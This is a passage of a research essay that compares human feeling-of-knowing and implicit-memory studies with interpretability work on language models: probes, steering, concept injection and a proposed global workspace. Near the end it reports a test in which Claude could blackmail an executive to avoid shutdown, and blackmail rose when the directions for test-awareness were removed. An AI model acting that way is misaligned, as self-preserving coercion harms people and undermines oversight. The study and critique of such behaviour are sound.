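Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. Koriat compares this to a computer's list of file names, which lets you check that a file exists without opening it. The main evidence for the monitor is that people's predictions about whether they know an answer are more accurate than chance. But people could achieve this by guessing from indirect clues, so their accuracy alone doesn't show direct access to the stored answer.

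Reder and Ritter (1992) proposed that the feeling of knowing reflects how familiar the question is. The best evidence comes from their experiments and others that exposed people to material in advance. Koriat (1995) reports in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* that exposure to parts of the question strengthened the feeling even when it did not improve memory, while exposure to the answer did not strengthen it. Someone who has just read the words "principality" and "Pyrenees" might feel surer of knowing which principality in the Pyrenees lies between France and Spain. If the feeling came from a monitor that detected the stored answer, exposure to the answer should have strengthened it instead.

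Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing reflects how much comes to mind when a person searches for the answer, such as fragments of the word, related facts and similar names. People can't directly tell which of these are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling as much as right ones.

To test this, Koriat gave 36 psychology students 95 questions, many of them chosen because they tend to produce wrong answers. The students wrote down an answer if they had one, rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, and later took the recognition test. Koriat then calculated the share of students who answered each question and the share of those answers that were right.

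For example, 30 of the 36 students might name a capital for Australia, but only 9 would be right, and the other 21 would say Sydney. Only 6 might name a capital for Burkina Faso, and 5 of them would be right. Most students don't know either capital, but Koriat's account predicts a much stronger feeling of knowing for Australia, even among students who leave the answer blank.

The results fit this account. The feeling of knowing rose with the share of students who gave any answer, whether or not students later recognized the right one. A stronger feeling went with better recognition on questions that mostly brought right answers to mind, but the relation disappeared or reversed on the deceptive questions. A noisy monitor could explain a weak relation, but not a reversed one, in which people feel surer about answers they are less likely to recognize.

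Two accounts of the feeling of knowing, one based on familiarity and the other on how much comes to mind, both predict confident errors. Australia is familiar to people who have never learned its capital, and "Sydney" comes to mind easily. Both accounts can also explain why the feeling is usually right. People tend to know more about familiar topics, and what they have learned usually brings more right answers to mind than wrong ones. The accounts are compatible, and later experiments found effects of both.

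People also have less private information about their memory than one might expect. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) tried to predict how students who had failed to recall an answer would do when tested on it later. The share of other people who could recall the answer predicted this better than the student's own feeling of knowing. The student's feeling was still a better predictor than other people's average feeling about the same question, so it contained some information specific to that student.

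### Probes that detect familiarity

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may work like the feeling of knowing. It could be detecting that the question mentions a familiar name, or that the model has retrieved a lot about that name. In either case, it would fail on questions like the one about Australia.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had two models complete 12,293 sentences about facts from the public database Wikidata. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is wrong, but it rests on a real association between the two names. If the sentence is about the obscure Brenda Johnston, the model might write "Portland" with almost nothing to go on. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is a mistake of the first sort. Obama taught law there.)

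To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If they changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the error counted as associated, meaning that the model had relied on what it had stored about the name. The other errors counted as unassociated. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers then measured how well various signals separated correct answers from each kind of error:

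| AUC for Llama 3 8B | Correct answers vs. associated errors | Correct answers vs. unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views require no access to the model, yet they detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. Page views and answer probabilities were useless for detecting associated errors, just as the feeling of knowing was useless for Koriat's deceptive questions.

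A single overall score would hide this problem. When a test set mixes two kinds of error, a probe's AUC is the average of its AUCs for each kind, weighted by how common they are. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a probe with the scores in the first row would have an overall AUC of

$$0.16 \times 0.69 + 0.84 \times 0.93 \approx 0.89$$

Such a probe would be less useful to users who mostly ask about famous people and places, because associated errors made up about 29% of the errors on the most popular subjects.

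The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, slightly below its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had been answering correctly.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Their sorting method exaggerates the effect somewhat, because an associated error by definition depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. A probe on attention to the name was therefore unlikely to tell these errors from correct answers. The probe on the last position is a fairer test, and its score of 0.69 is well above chance. That probe may have detected something about truth or learned which types of question mislead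 the model most often.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found what looks like a familiarity signal inside Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They counted a basketball player, movie, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features separated known from unknown names across all four types.

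These features influenced the models' behavior. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest chat model refused nearly all the test questions about unknown names and also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature led it to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

These features also influenced what the model said about its knowledge. The model leaned toward yes when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, even if the name was unknown. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it less inclined to say yes about known names, and strengthening the known-name feature made it slightly more inclined to say yes about unknown ones. The model's claims to know something therefore depend partly on familiarity, as Reder and Ritter proposed for people. But a model can recognize a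 name without knowing the answer. The known-name feature would presumably be active for Obama whether the model went on to write "Honolulu" or "Chicago".

Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something, such as the cause of a fire, is unknown or undisclosed. This feature is closer to a signal of uncertainty about the answer, though the test questions included unfamiliar names, so familiarity could account for part of the score.

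### Asking models what they know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made an early case in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models can judge their own knowledge. In one test, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the prompt also included several of the model's own answers to the question. The researchers also trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output partly predicted success in arithmetic and programming, though its probabilities there were often too high or too low.

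The first result is an output probability, and the second comes from a trained classifier, as a probe's score does, so neither is a report in words. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have learned how hard questions are in general. When they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, each model predicted its own success only somewhat better than it predicted the other's.

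Xia and colleagues asked models for actual reports in their word-naming experiment. A model could give the word that matched a definition, say it was in a tip-of-the-tongue state, or say it didn't know the word. If these reports are informative, models should report a tip-of-the-tongue state more often for words they can recognize than for words they can't.

The researchers measured this with an odds ratio. If a model claims the state for 80% of the recognizable words, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If it claims the state for 79% of the unrecognizable words, the odds are about 3.76. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.06, the same ratio Xia and colleagues found when they asked right after rejecting a model's wrong answer. A ratio of 1 would mean that models are equally likely to claim the state for either kind of word, so their reports would be uninformative. The interval runs from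 0.75 to 1.50, so a modest effect is possible. At 1.50, the rates could be 80% and 73%.

The recognition test may have made the reports look worse than they are. Given the first letter as a cue, models produced many of the English words they had failed to recognize, so some of their claims about those words were probably right. It would be fairer to compare the reports with the cue test. But at least one report was clearly wrong by that standard too. After the experimenters rejected "isolationism", Qwen2.5-72B answered that it didn't know the word they wanted, although it produced that word, "unilateralism", every time it was given the first letter.

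How often a model claims to be in the state depends mostly on its family. Tested on 1,503 English words, Gemma-3-27B claimed it 4 times and Mistral-7B 1,468 times, while the number of words a model failed to name but could recognize ranged only from 132 to 521 across 14 models. The rate also depends on when the model is asked. Llama-3.1-70B claimed the state for 10 of the 1,503 words when asked in a new conversation. When asked after a rejected answer, it claimed the state for 78% of the words it had failed to name but could recognize. In signal detection terms, the response criterion shifted a lot while sensitivity stayed close to zero.

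(Rejecting the answer has a drawback that Koriat had pointed out in studies of people. If someone answers "Liechtenstein" when the right answer is Andorra, and the experimenter then asks whether they would recognize the answer, the person can infer that they were wrong.)

Xia and colleagues also asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were of picking the right word from four options. They compared these ratings with several signals that they computed from the same models:

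| Signal | AUC for words a model could name vs. words it could not |
|---|---|
| Written rating, with instructions to use the whole scale | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognize the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 |
| Disagreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability that its own answer is true | 0.72–0.84 |

The first two rows make the most informative comparison, because both concern recognition and neither requires the model to attempt the word first. The probability of "Yes" contains information that the written rating mostly loses. This may be partly because models used only 3 to 19 different numbers in their ratings, which produces many ties.

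The computed signals predicted whether a model could name a word, but almost none predicted whether it would recognize a word it had failed to name. The other five models' failure rate on a word predicted a model's failure with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, better than any probe on that model's own hidden states. In people, too, other people's success was a better predictor than the person's own feeling of knowing.

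### Concept injection

The reports in the word-naming test were nearly useless, but other experiments suggest that models have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice changes to their hidden states. To get a pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's hidden states for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the pattern to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected anything.

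At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In successful trials, the model reported an injection before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. The injections didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree as the explanation.

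A 20% success rate sounds poor, but it may partly reflect a strict criterion. With a true false alarm rate of 3%, a run of 100 trials without a false alarm would happen only about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably no higher than that. At 3%, sensitivity would be

$$d' = z(0.20) - z(0.03) \approx -0.84 + 1.88 = 1.04$$

and it would be higher if false alarms are rarer. There is some direct evidence that the criterion matters. Macar and colleagues (2026) found that adding a learned pattern to the activity of Gemma 3 27B raised its detection reports by about 75% while leaving most of the underlying computation unchanged.

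In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When the researchers also injected the pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model more often answered that the word was intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the model's earlier hidden states.

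Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might detect that something is odd without being able to tell that the oddity is in its hidden states. They repeated the injection test on open models and added a condition that left the hidden states alone and put the oddity in the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B detected injections at well above its false alarm rate, but it also reported an injection in many trials with an odd prompt. When given a choice between an injection, an odd prompt and nothing, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B could not tell injections from odd prompts either.

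This weakens the case for introspection in those models, but it doesn't settle the question for Claude, whose hidden states Singh and colleagues could not access. The test may also be too strict. If a person noticed a sudden craving for bread without knowing whether it came from an advertisement or an electrode in the brain, we would still say they had noticed the craving. An odd prompt changes a model's hidden states too, so a model that could detect an unusual preoccupation with bread might well report it in both conditions.

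Singh and colleagues have a stronger objection to a different kind of test, in which models learn to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. The models had probably learned to classify the text, which doesn't require access to their own hidden states.

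Singh and colleagues also argue that no behavioral test can establish introspection in the strong sense of a second process that monitors the first. A model that labels a movie review as positive uses its hidden states to do so, and nobody calls that introspection. Lindsey accepts that the experiments do not directly demonstrate such a process.

### When a report is evidence of knowledge

A model's claim to know an answer is evidence that it does if the model makes such claims more often when it knows the answer than when it doesn't. We can therefore judge whether to trust the claim without settling what introspection is.

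The share of tip-of-the-tongue claims that turn out to be true can be very misleading. Among the English words that models failed to name, recognizable words outnumbered unrecognizable ones by about 11.2 to 1, so a model that claimed a tip-of-the-tongue state for every failure would be right 92% of the time. In the earlier example, where the model makes the claim for 80% of recognizable words and 79% of unrecognizable ones, a claim raises the chance that the word is recognizable only from 91.8% to 91.9%. Anyone reporting how often such claims are correct should also report how often the model makes them for unrecognizable words.

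A claim can pass this test just by tracking familiarity, so the test should include questions for which familiarity doesn't predict knowledge. Questions about famous people that the model often gets wrong are a good choice, because they resemble Koriat's deceptive questions. If the model is as confident about Obama's birthplace when its answer is wrong as when it is right, its confidence isn't evidence that it knows the birthplace, even if the same ratings reliably separate Obama from Brenda Johnston.

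Researchers can also repeat the experiments on advance exposure in a way that would be impossible with people. They could train one copy of a model on many sentences about an invented person that never mention a birthplace, and another copy on a few sentences that do. If the model's reports depend on familiarity, the first copy would be more likely to claim to know the birthplace. If only the second copy claims to know it, and doesn't claim to know facts that its training left out, the reports depend on knowing the birthplace.

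## Testing whether the model uses the information

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the model and observing what happens, even when the model's reports are unreliable. Brain research shows why decoding alone can't answer this question.

### Decodable patterns in the brain

Haynes and Rees (2005) scanned people's brains while showing them striped patterns tilted in one of two directions. In one condition, a mask hid the pattern so well that people guessed its tilt no better than chance. A classifier using activity in V1 still identified the tilt more often than chance. In V2 and V3, the next visual areas, the classifier failed for the hidden patterns.

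Information about the tilt had reached the cortex, but people couldn't use it to answer. It may have affected them in other ways, because earlier experiments found that a tilted pattern people cannot see still changes how later patterns look to them. Researchers who claim that information goes unused should therefore specify the task.

*Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out* (Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, 2007) reports the shape experiment mentioned earlier. The decodable pattern was stronger on correct trials in the lateral occipital complex, which responds to the shapes of objects, but not in the early areas that map the visual field.

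*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* treats this comparison of correct and incorrect trials as one way to test whether the brain uses the information. It is a sensible first test, but it can fail in both directions. If the early areas register the object equally well on every trial and the mistakes happen later, the patterns in those areas will be the same on correct and incorrect trials, even though the volunteers need them to do the task. A pattern could also be stronger on correct trials only because people were paying more attention, which improves both the pattern and the answer.

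The location of the link also varies between studies. Williams and colleagues found it in one part of the lateral occipital complex but not in another, according to *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*. That later study compared brain patterns with judgments of how similar shapes looked, and found the reverse. Neither study changed the patterns, so neither could show directly what depended on them.

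### Covert face recognition

People with prosopagnosia can see a face but cannot recognize whose it is, even if they know the person well. Some still respond to familiar faces. Bauer (1984) showed a patient photographs of famous people and people he knew, and read out five names for each. The patient picked the right name no more often than chance (20%), but his skin conductance, a measure of sweating, was highest for the right name on about 60% of the faces. De Haan, Young and Newcombe (1987) found that another patient learned to pair faces with their true names more easily than with false ones.

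The results from such patients could come from damage to a single store, rather than from an intact store of faces that has lost its connection to awareness. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) showed this by training an artificial network with units for faces, names and facts about people, such as whether someone was an actor or a politician. They then removed some of the units that linked the faces to the rest.

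The damaged network was poor at naming faces, but it relearned the correct names faster than it learned wrong ones and responded more quickly to familiar faces than to new ones. It also classified a name as an actor's or a politician's faster when the accompanying face belonged to someone with the same occupation. The network had no second store that could have produced these effects.

Made-up numbers show how this works. Before the damage, a face sends 10 units of input to the right name and almost none to the others, so the right name always wins. Each connection helps to store many faces, so removing some of them weakens the right input and also upsets the balance that kept the wrong inputs near zero. Suppose that after the damage the right name gets 1 unit on average and each wrong name gets 0, all with a standard deviation of 2.8. The right name then gets more input than any particular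 wrong name 60% of the time:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2.8 \times \sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.60$$

If there are ten names, the right one has to score higher than all nine others, which happens only about 17% of the time, so the network usually gives a wrong name. Relearning the right name means raising its input from 1 to 10, while learning a false name means raising that name's input from 0 to 10, so the right name needs about 10% less training. In a priming test, the same small extra input makes the network slightly faster on average, which an experimenter will detect with enough trials.

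The direct test requires the right name to beat every other name, while the indirect tests add up small advantages. Both kinds of test depend on the same damaged connections.

The network does not prove that patients' brains work this way. Burton and colleagues (1991) had already simulated covert recognition with a model in which the knowledge is intact and only the connections leading to it are weak. In a language model, the first account corresponds to a fact the model learned badly, and the second to a fact it learned well but cannot output. Either could lead a probe to rank the right answer slightly above the wrong ones, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model contains a complete hidden answer.

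### Removing, adding and swapping

The simplest intervention on a language model removes a direction from its hidden states. If $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

A probe that reads only this direction now gets the same value for every input. If the model was using the information, it should do worse on tasks that need it and about as well as before on others.

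In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made it standard to test whether a model uses information by removing that information and measuring the effect. They trained a probe to read a grammatical property from the language model BERT, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could read the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at filling in missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not predict how much BERT depended on that property. For example, probes could read where phrases began and ended, but removing this information made almost no difference to BERT's performance.

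Removing a direction can make a model seem to rely on a piece of information more than it does, because the same direction may carry other information. For example, a model that loses a direction for grammatical number might fail at a grammatical number task because the removal has damaged its representation of the whole sentence. Removing random directions is a weak control for this, since most of them carry little that the model needs. A better control removes a different property that a probe can read, or changes the hidden state by the same amount. Tests based on removal can also miss information that the model does use, because the model may have a second copy that a linear probe doesn't detect, or later layers may recompute the information from the text.

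Steering adds to a direction instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model uses $v$ to represent that a problem is unsolvable, a positive $\alpha$ should make it treat solvable problems as unsolvable, and a negative $\alpha$ should do the opposite. The change should also carry over to other tasks that depend on the same fact.

The main risk of steering is that a large enough push can change behavior through a direction the model doesn't normally use. Suppose ordinary hidden states vary between −1 and 1 along $v$, and the output doesn't change over that range. Setting $\alpha$ to 20 may still change the output dramatically, but this only shows what the model does in a state it never reaches without steering. Steering can also make a word more likely without changing what the model has computed about the problem. If it raises the rate of "unsolvable" answers by the same amount for solvable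 and unsolvable problems, it has only moved the response criterion.

Swapping avoids unnatural amounts by taking them from another input. A researcher runs a model on a question about the capital of France and another about the capital of Italy, then copies a hidden state from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes from Rome to Paris, that hidden state carried whatever made the difference. But a whole hidden state carries a lot of information, and at a late layer it may already contain "Paris", in which case the swap only copied the answer. A narrower swap exchanges only the amounts along two directions, such as those for France and Italy. This still mixes parts of two inputs in a way that may never occur naturally.

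### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) applies steering to a gap between probe results and the model's answers. It uses 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by deleting necessary information or adding a contradiction. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 when asked how many license plates are possible if their two letters must be both different and the same.

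The researchers trained two linear probes on hidden states from the models' written solutions. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was unsolvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model would treat it as unsolvable in its response. On the license plate problem, the knowledge probe was correct, and the verbalization probe correctly predicted that Llama would try to solve it.

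The researchers steered four of their seven models:

| Model | AUC, knowledge probe | AUC, verbalization probe | Cosine between the two directions | Steering changed how often the model called problems unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | Yes |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | No |

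A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Xiros and colleagues conclude that knowledge and verbalization have separate representations. The directions do differ, but they are far more similar than two random directions, which have a cosine very close to 0 in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even two probes trained for the same purpose on different problems would not match perfectly, and the study does not report how similar they would be.

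Xiros and colleagues also conclude that when a model invents an answer to an unsolvable problem, the change is mainly in its verbalization, and its knowledge stays the same. Their training method made this result likely in advance. The verbalization probe was trained to separate responses that call a problem unsolvable from responses that try to solve it, so its output should differ more between the two than that of a probe trained on something else. When a prompt warned that problems might be unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's classification changed on 24% of unsolvable problems for Qwen3 4B, and only the knowledge probe's changed on 10%. But in the knowledge probe's training data, each problem had the same label under every prompt, which trains a probe to ignore the prompt.

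The steering results don't have this problem. In Qwen3 4B, pushing hidden states toward "unsolvable" made the model reject many problems that it could have solved. Without steering, it called about 1% of the solvable problems unsolvable. Strong steering along the verbalization direction, or along both directions combined, raised this to between 60% and 80%. Xiros and colleagues call this catastrophic, and for the model's mathematical performance it is. We would expect this increase if the model acts on these directions, but also if the push only promotes the word "unsolvable", and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

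The researchers then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe estimated a more than 50% chance that the problem was unsolvable. With this change, Qwen3 4B rejected more of the unsolvable problems and few of the solvable ones. This could be a useful fix, but the steering depended on the probe's output, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had begun to use its own knowledge. In Qwen3 30B, steering along the knowledge direction alone worked best.

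In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probes' readings as intended but had no detectable effect on the answers at any strength. Both of Gemma's probes were more accurate than the corresponding probes for Qwen3 4B, where steering did change the answers, so a probe's accuracy did not predict whether steering along its direction would affect them. The researchers steered each model at only one layer, so Gemma and Llama may still use information about solvability at another layer or in another form.

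Other studies of the same question also have conflicting results. According to Xiros and colleagues, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) could decode a model's assessment of whether a problem was solvable, but steering the model along the decoded direction did not change its final answers. When Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) removed the directions that separate answerable from unanswerable questions about a text, models became worse at declining to answer. Lavi and colleagues (2026) chose directions by their effect on how often a model declines to answer, rather than by probe accuracy.

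### A global workspace in language models

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialized processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, treat entry into the workspace as all there is to being conscious of something. They take this position in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which collects invited responses to a study by the AI company Anthropic.

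That study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started from what a model could say. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a tiny change in the hidden state would change the final hidden state at the same position and at all later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts gave one matrix, $J_\ell$. Combined with the output matrix $W_U$, it turns any hidden state $h$ into a score for every token:

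$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)$$

where "norm" rescales the numbers as the model itself does before its output step. A high score for "spider" means that the hidden state contains something that tends, across many texts, to make the model write "spider" now or later. Without the averaging, the method would also pick up information that leads to the word only in one particular text.

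The method gives each token its own direction at each layer. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations they can form the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a matrix like $J_\ell$. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. It had meaningful content from roughly a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

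The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information by swapping one concept for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears among the top scores although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts along the directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude answered 6. Because the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", they also tried swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network than the answer swap, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

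To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the hidden state, the researchers used another method to build probes for such unspoken steps, then split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part usually explained 10 to 15% of the direction, but swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted on 61% of questions. Swapping the much larger outside part did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also kept that part from influencing the J-space later on. Most of what these probes read therefore had little effect on the answer by itself.

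One experiment shows the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representation. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" was about equally decodable in all four tasks, so a probe would have given the same result each time, even though the swap affected only two of them.

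### What a model keeps and loses without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared the tokens the model was already likely to write next, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its choice of the next word.

With the directions removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, recognizing acceptable sentences and finding answers in a passage. With the strongest removal, its accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken middle step dropped to near zero. It also did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped less when it could write out its reasoning,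 probably because the written steps partly replaced the missing directions.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived the removal as automatic or shallow. The contrast between multiple-choice questions and trivia also looks like the contrast between recognition and recall, since only the trivia questions made the model produce the answer itself. A more mundane possibility is that the model activates the answer to a trivia question while still processing the question, before the answer is a likely next word. The removal would then delete the answer, which would do less harm when the question lists it as an option.

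Another difficulty is that removing directions tied to words may change a model's behavior just by changing what it writes. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in the invited commentaries that the removal may simply have stopped the model from writing these words. A model that has not written "this is a test" may then act differently, whatever it represented before it started writing.

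### Whether the workspace separates implicit from explicit knowledge

If information inside such a workspace were explicit knowledge and information outside it were implicit, researchers could settle many disputes about probes by checking where the information was. Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence for part of this. They took a concept that the model had chosen to name and swapped it for another. Swapping the part of the representation inside the J-space brought the new concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the part outside did so in 5%.

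The method searches for directions that make words more likely, so a link to report is partly built in. The link to reasoning is more impressive because it is not built in. The same swap of one country for another could change Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, which comes close to Block's notion of access. Across 16 kinds of question, though, such swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and they failed most often when the original concept was weakly present in the J-space.

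The problem arises with information outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. Claude broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, Claude correctly answered 46. This time numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

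Gurnee and colleagues compare the first case to blindsight because the line length guides the model's behavior but isn't in a form the model reports from. But GY denies seeing anything even when asked about a flash, whereas Claude gives the line length when asked. Its knowledge of the length is more like a person's knowledge of their phone number while they are thinking about something else. Information missing from the J-space at one moment may therefore still be accessible.

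Information in the J-space may also go unreported, since a word there is at most something the model is ready to say. The researchers made Claude begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The token "BUT" then became prominent in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose. Claude might have reported an objection if asked, but the experiment didn't test this.

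A version of Jacoby's exclusion test suggests that there may be no single line between implicit and explicit knowledge. As Dehaene and Naccache describe it, Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early layers of the workspace barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. In Jacoby's terms, inclusion ($I$) barely changed and failures of exclusion ($E$) rose, so the estimate of deliberate control, $R = I - E$, fell. Removing the same direction from the late layers made Claude less likely to produce "France" under either instruction. Naming a concept and deliberately avoiding it therefore depend on different layers, although both would normally count as signs of explicit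 knowledge.

The J-space is also only an approximation of what the model uses. It has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its readouts are sometimes unintelligible. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, argue in the same commentaries that the study gives strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but not yet for a unified workspace. These representations might affect the model in separate ways and share little except that each makes some word more likely.

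Nanda's group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the model was less capable or the group had made a mistake. On questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions, so that swapping countries also partly swaps their capitals. The swaps therefore do not yet show that this model reasons through a middle step.

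## Assumptions about people that do not hold for models

Psychologists who test for implicit knowledge usually assume that their subject is trying to do well, gives one answer at a time, and fails a test for the reasons people usually fail it. Many also assume that implicit and explicit knowledge come from separate systems in the brain. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model, though all are reasonable, or at least arguable, for people.

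### Dissociations and separate systems

When a patient does much better on one task than on another, neuropsychologists call the difference a single dissociation. It is weak evidence for separate systems. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but has trouble running. Walking still depends on the knee, but running demands more of it. Amnesic patients who complete word stems normally but can't recall the words they studied might likewise have a single damaged memory system, with recall demanding more of it.

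A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite pattern. *Double dissociation of memory capacities after bilateral occipital-lobe or medial temporal-lobe lesions* (1995) compares two patients, H.M. and L.H. H.M., who had damage to the medial temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, had normal visual priming but impaired recognition memory. L.H., who had damage to both occipital lobes at the back of the brain, had the reverse. L.H.'s results don't fit the explanation that recognition only demands more of a shared system, because then nobody should lose priming and keep recognition. *Double Dissociation Between Memory Systems Underlying Explicit and Implicit Memory* describes another patient with intact explicit memory and impaired visual priming, and concludes that separate systems are responsible. However, Berry, Shanks and Henson (2008) say in *A unitary signal-detection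 model of implicit and explicit memory* that later work with similar patients has cast doubt on this evidence.

Even a solid double dissociation can come from a single resource if two tasks depend on it in different ways. Suppose a patient with little of the resource left scores 60% on task A and 20% on task B, while a patient with more of it scores 65% on A and 90% on B. Each patient does much better on a different task, but they differ only in how much of the resource they have, and the patient with more of it scores higher on both tasks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact and warns against inferring separate modules from it.

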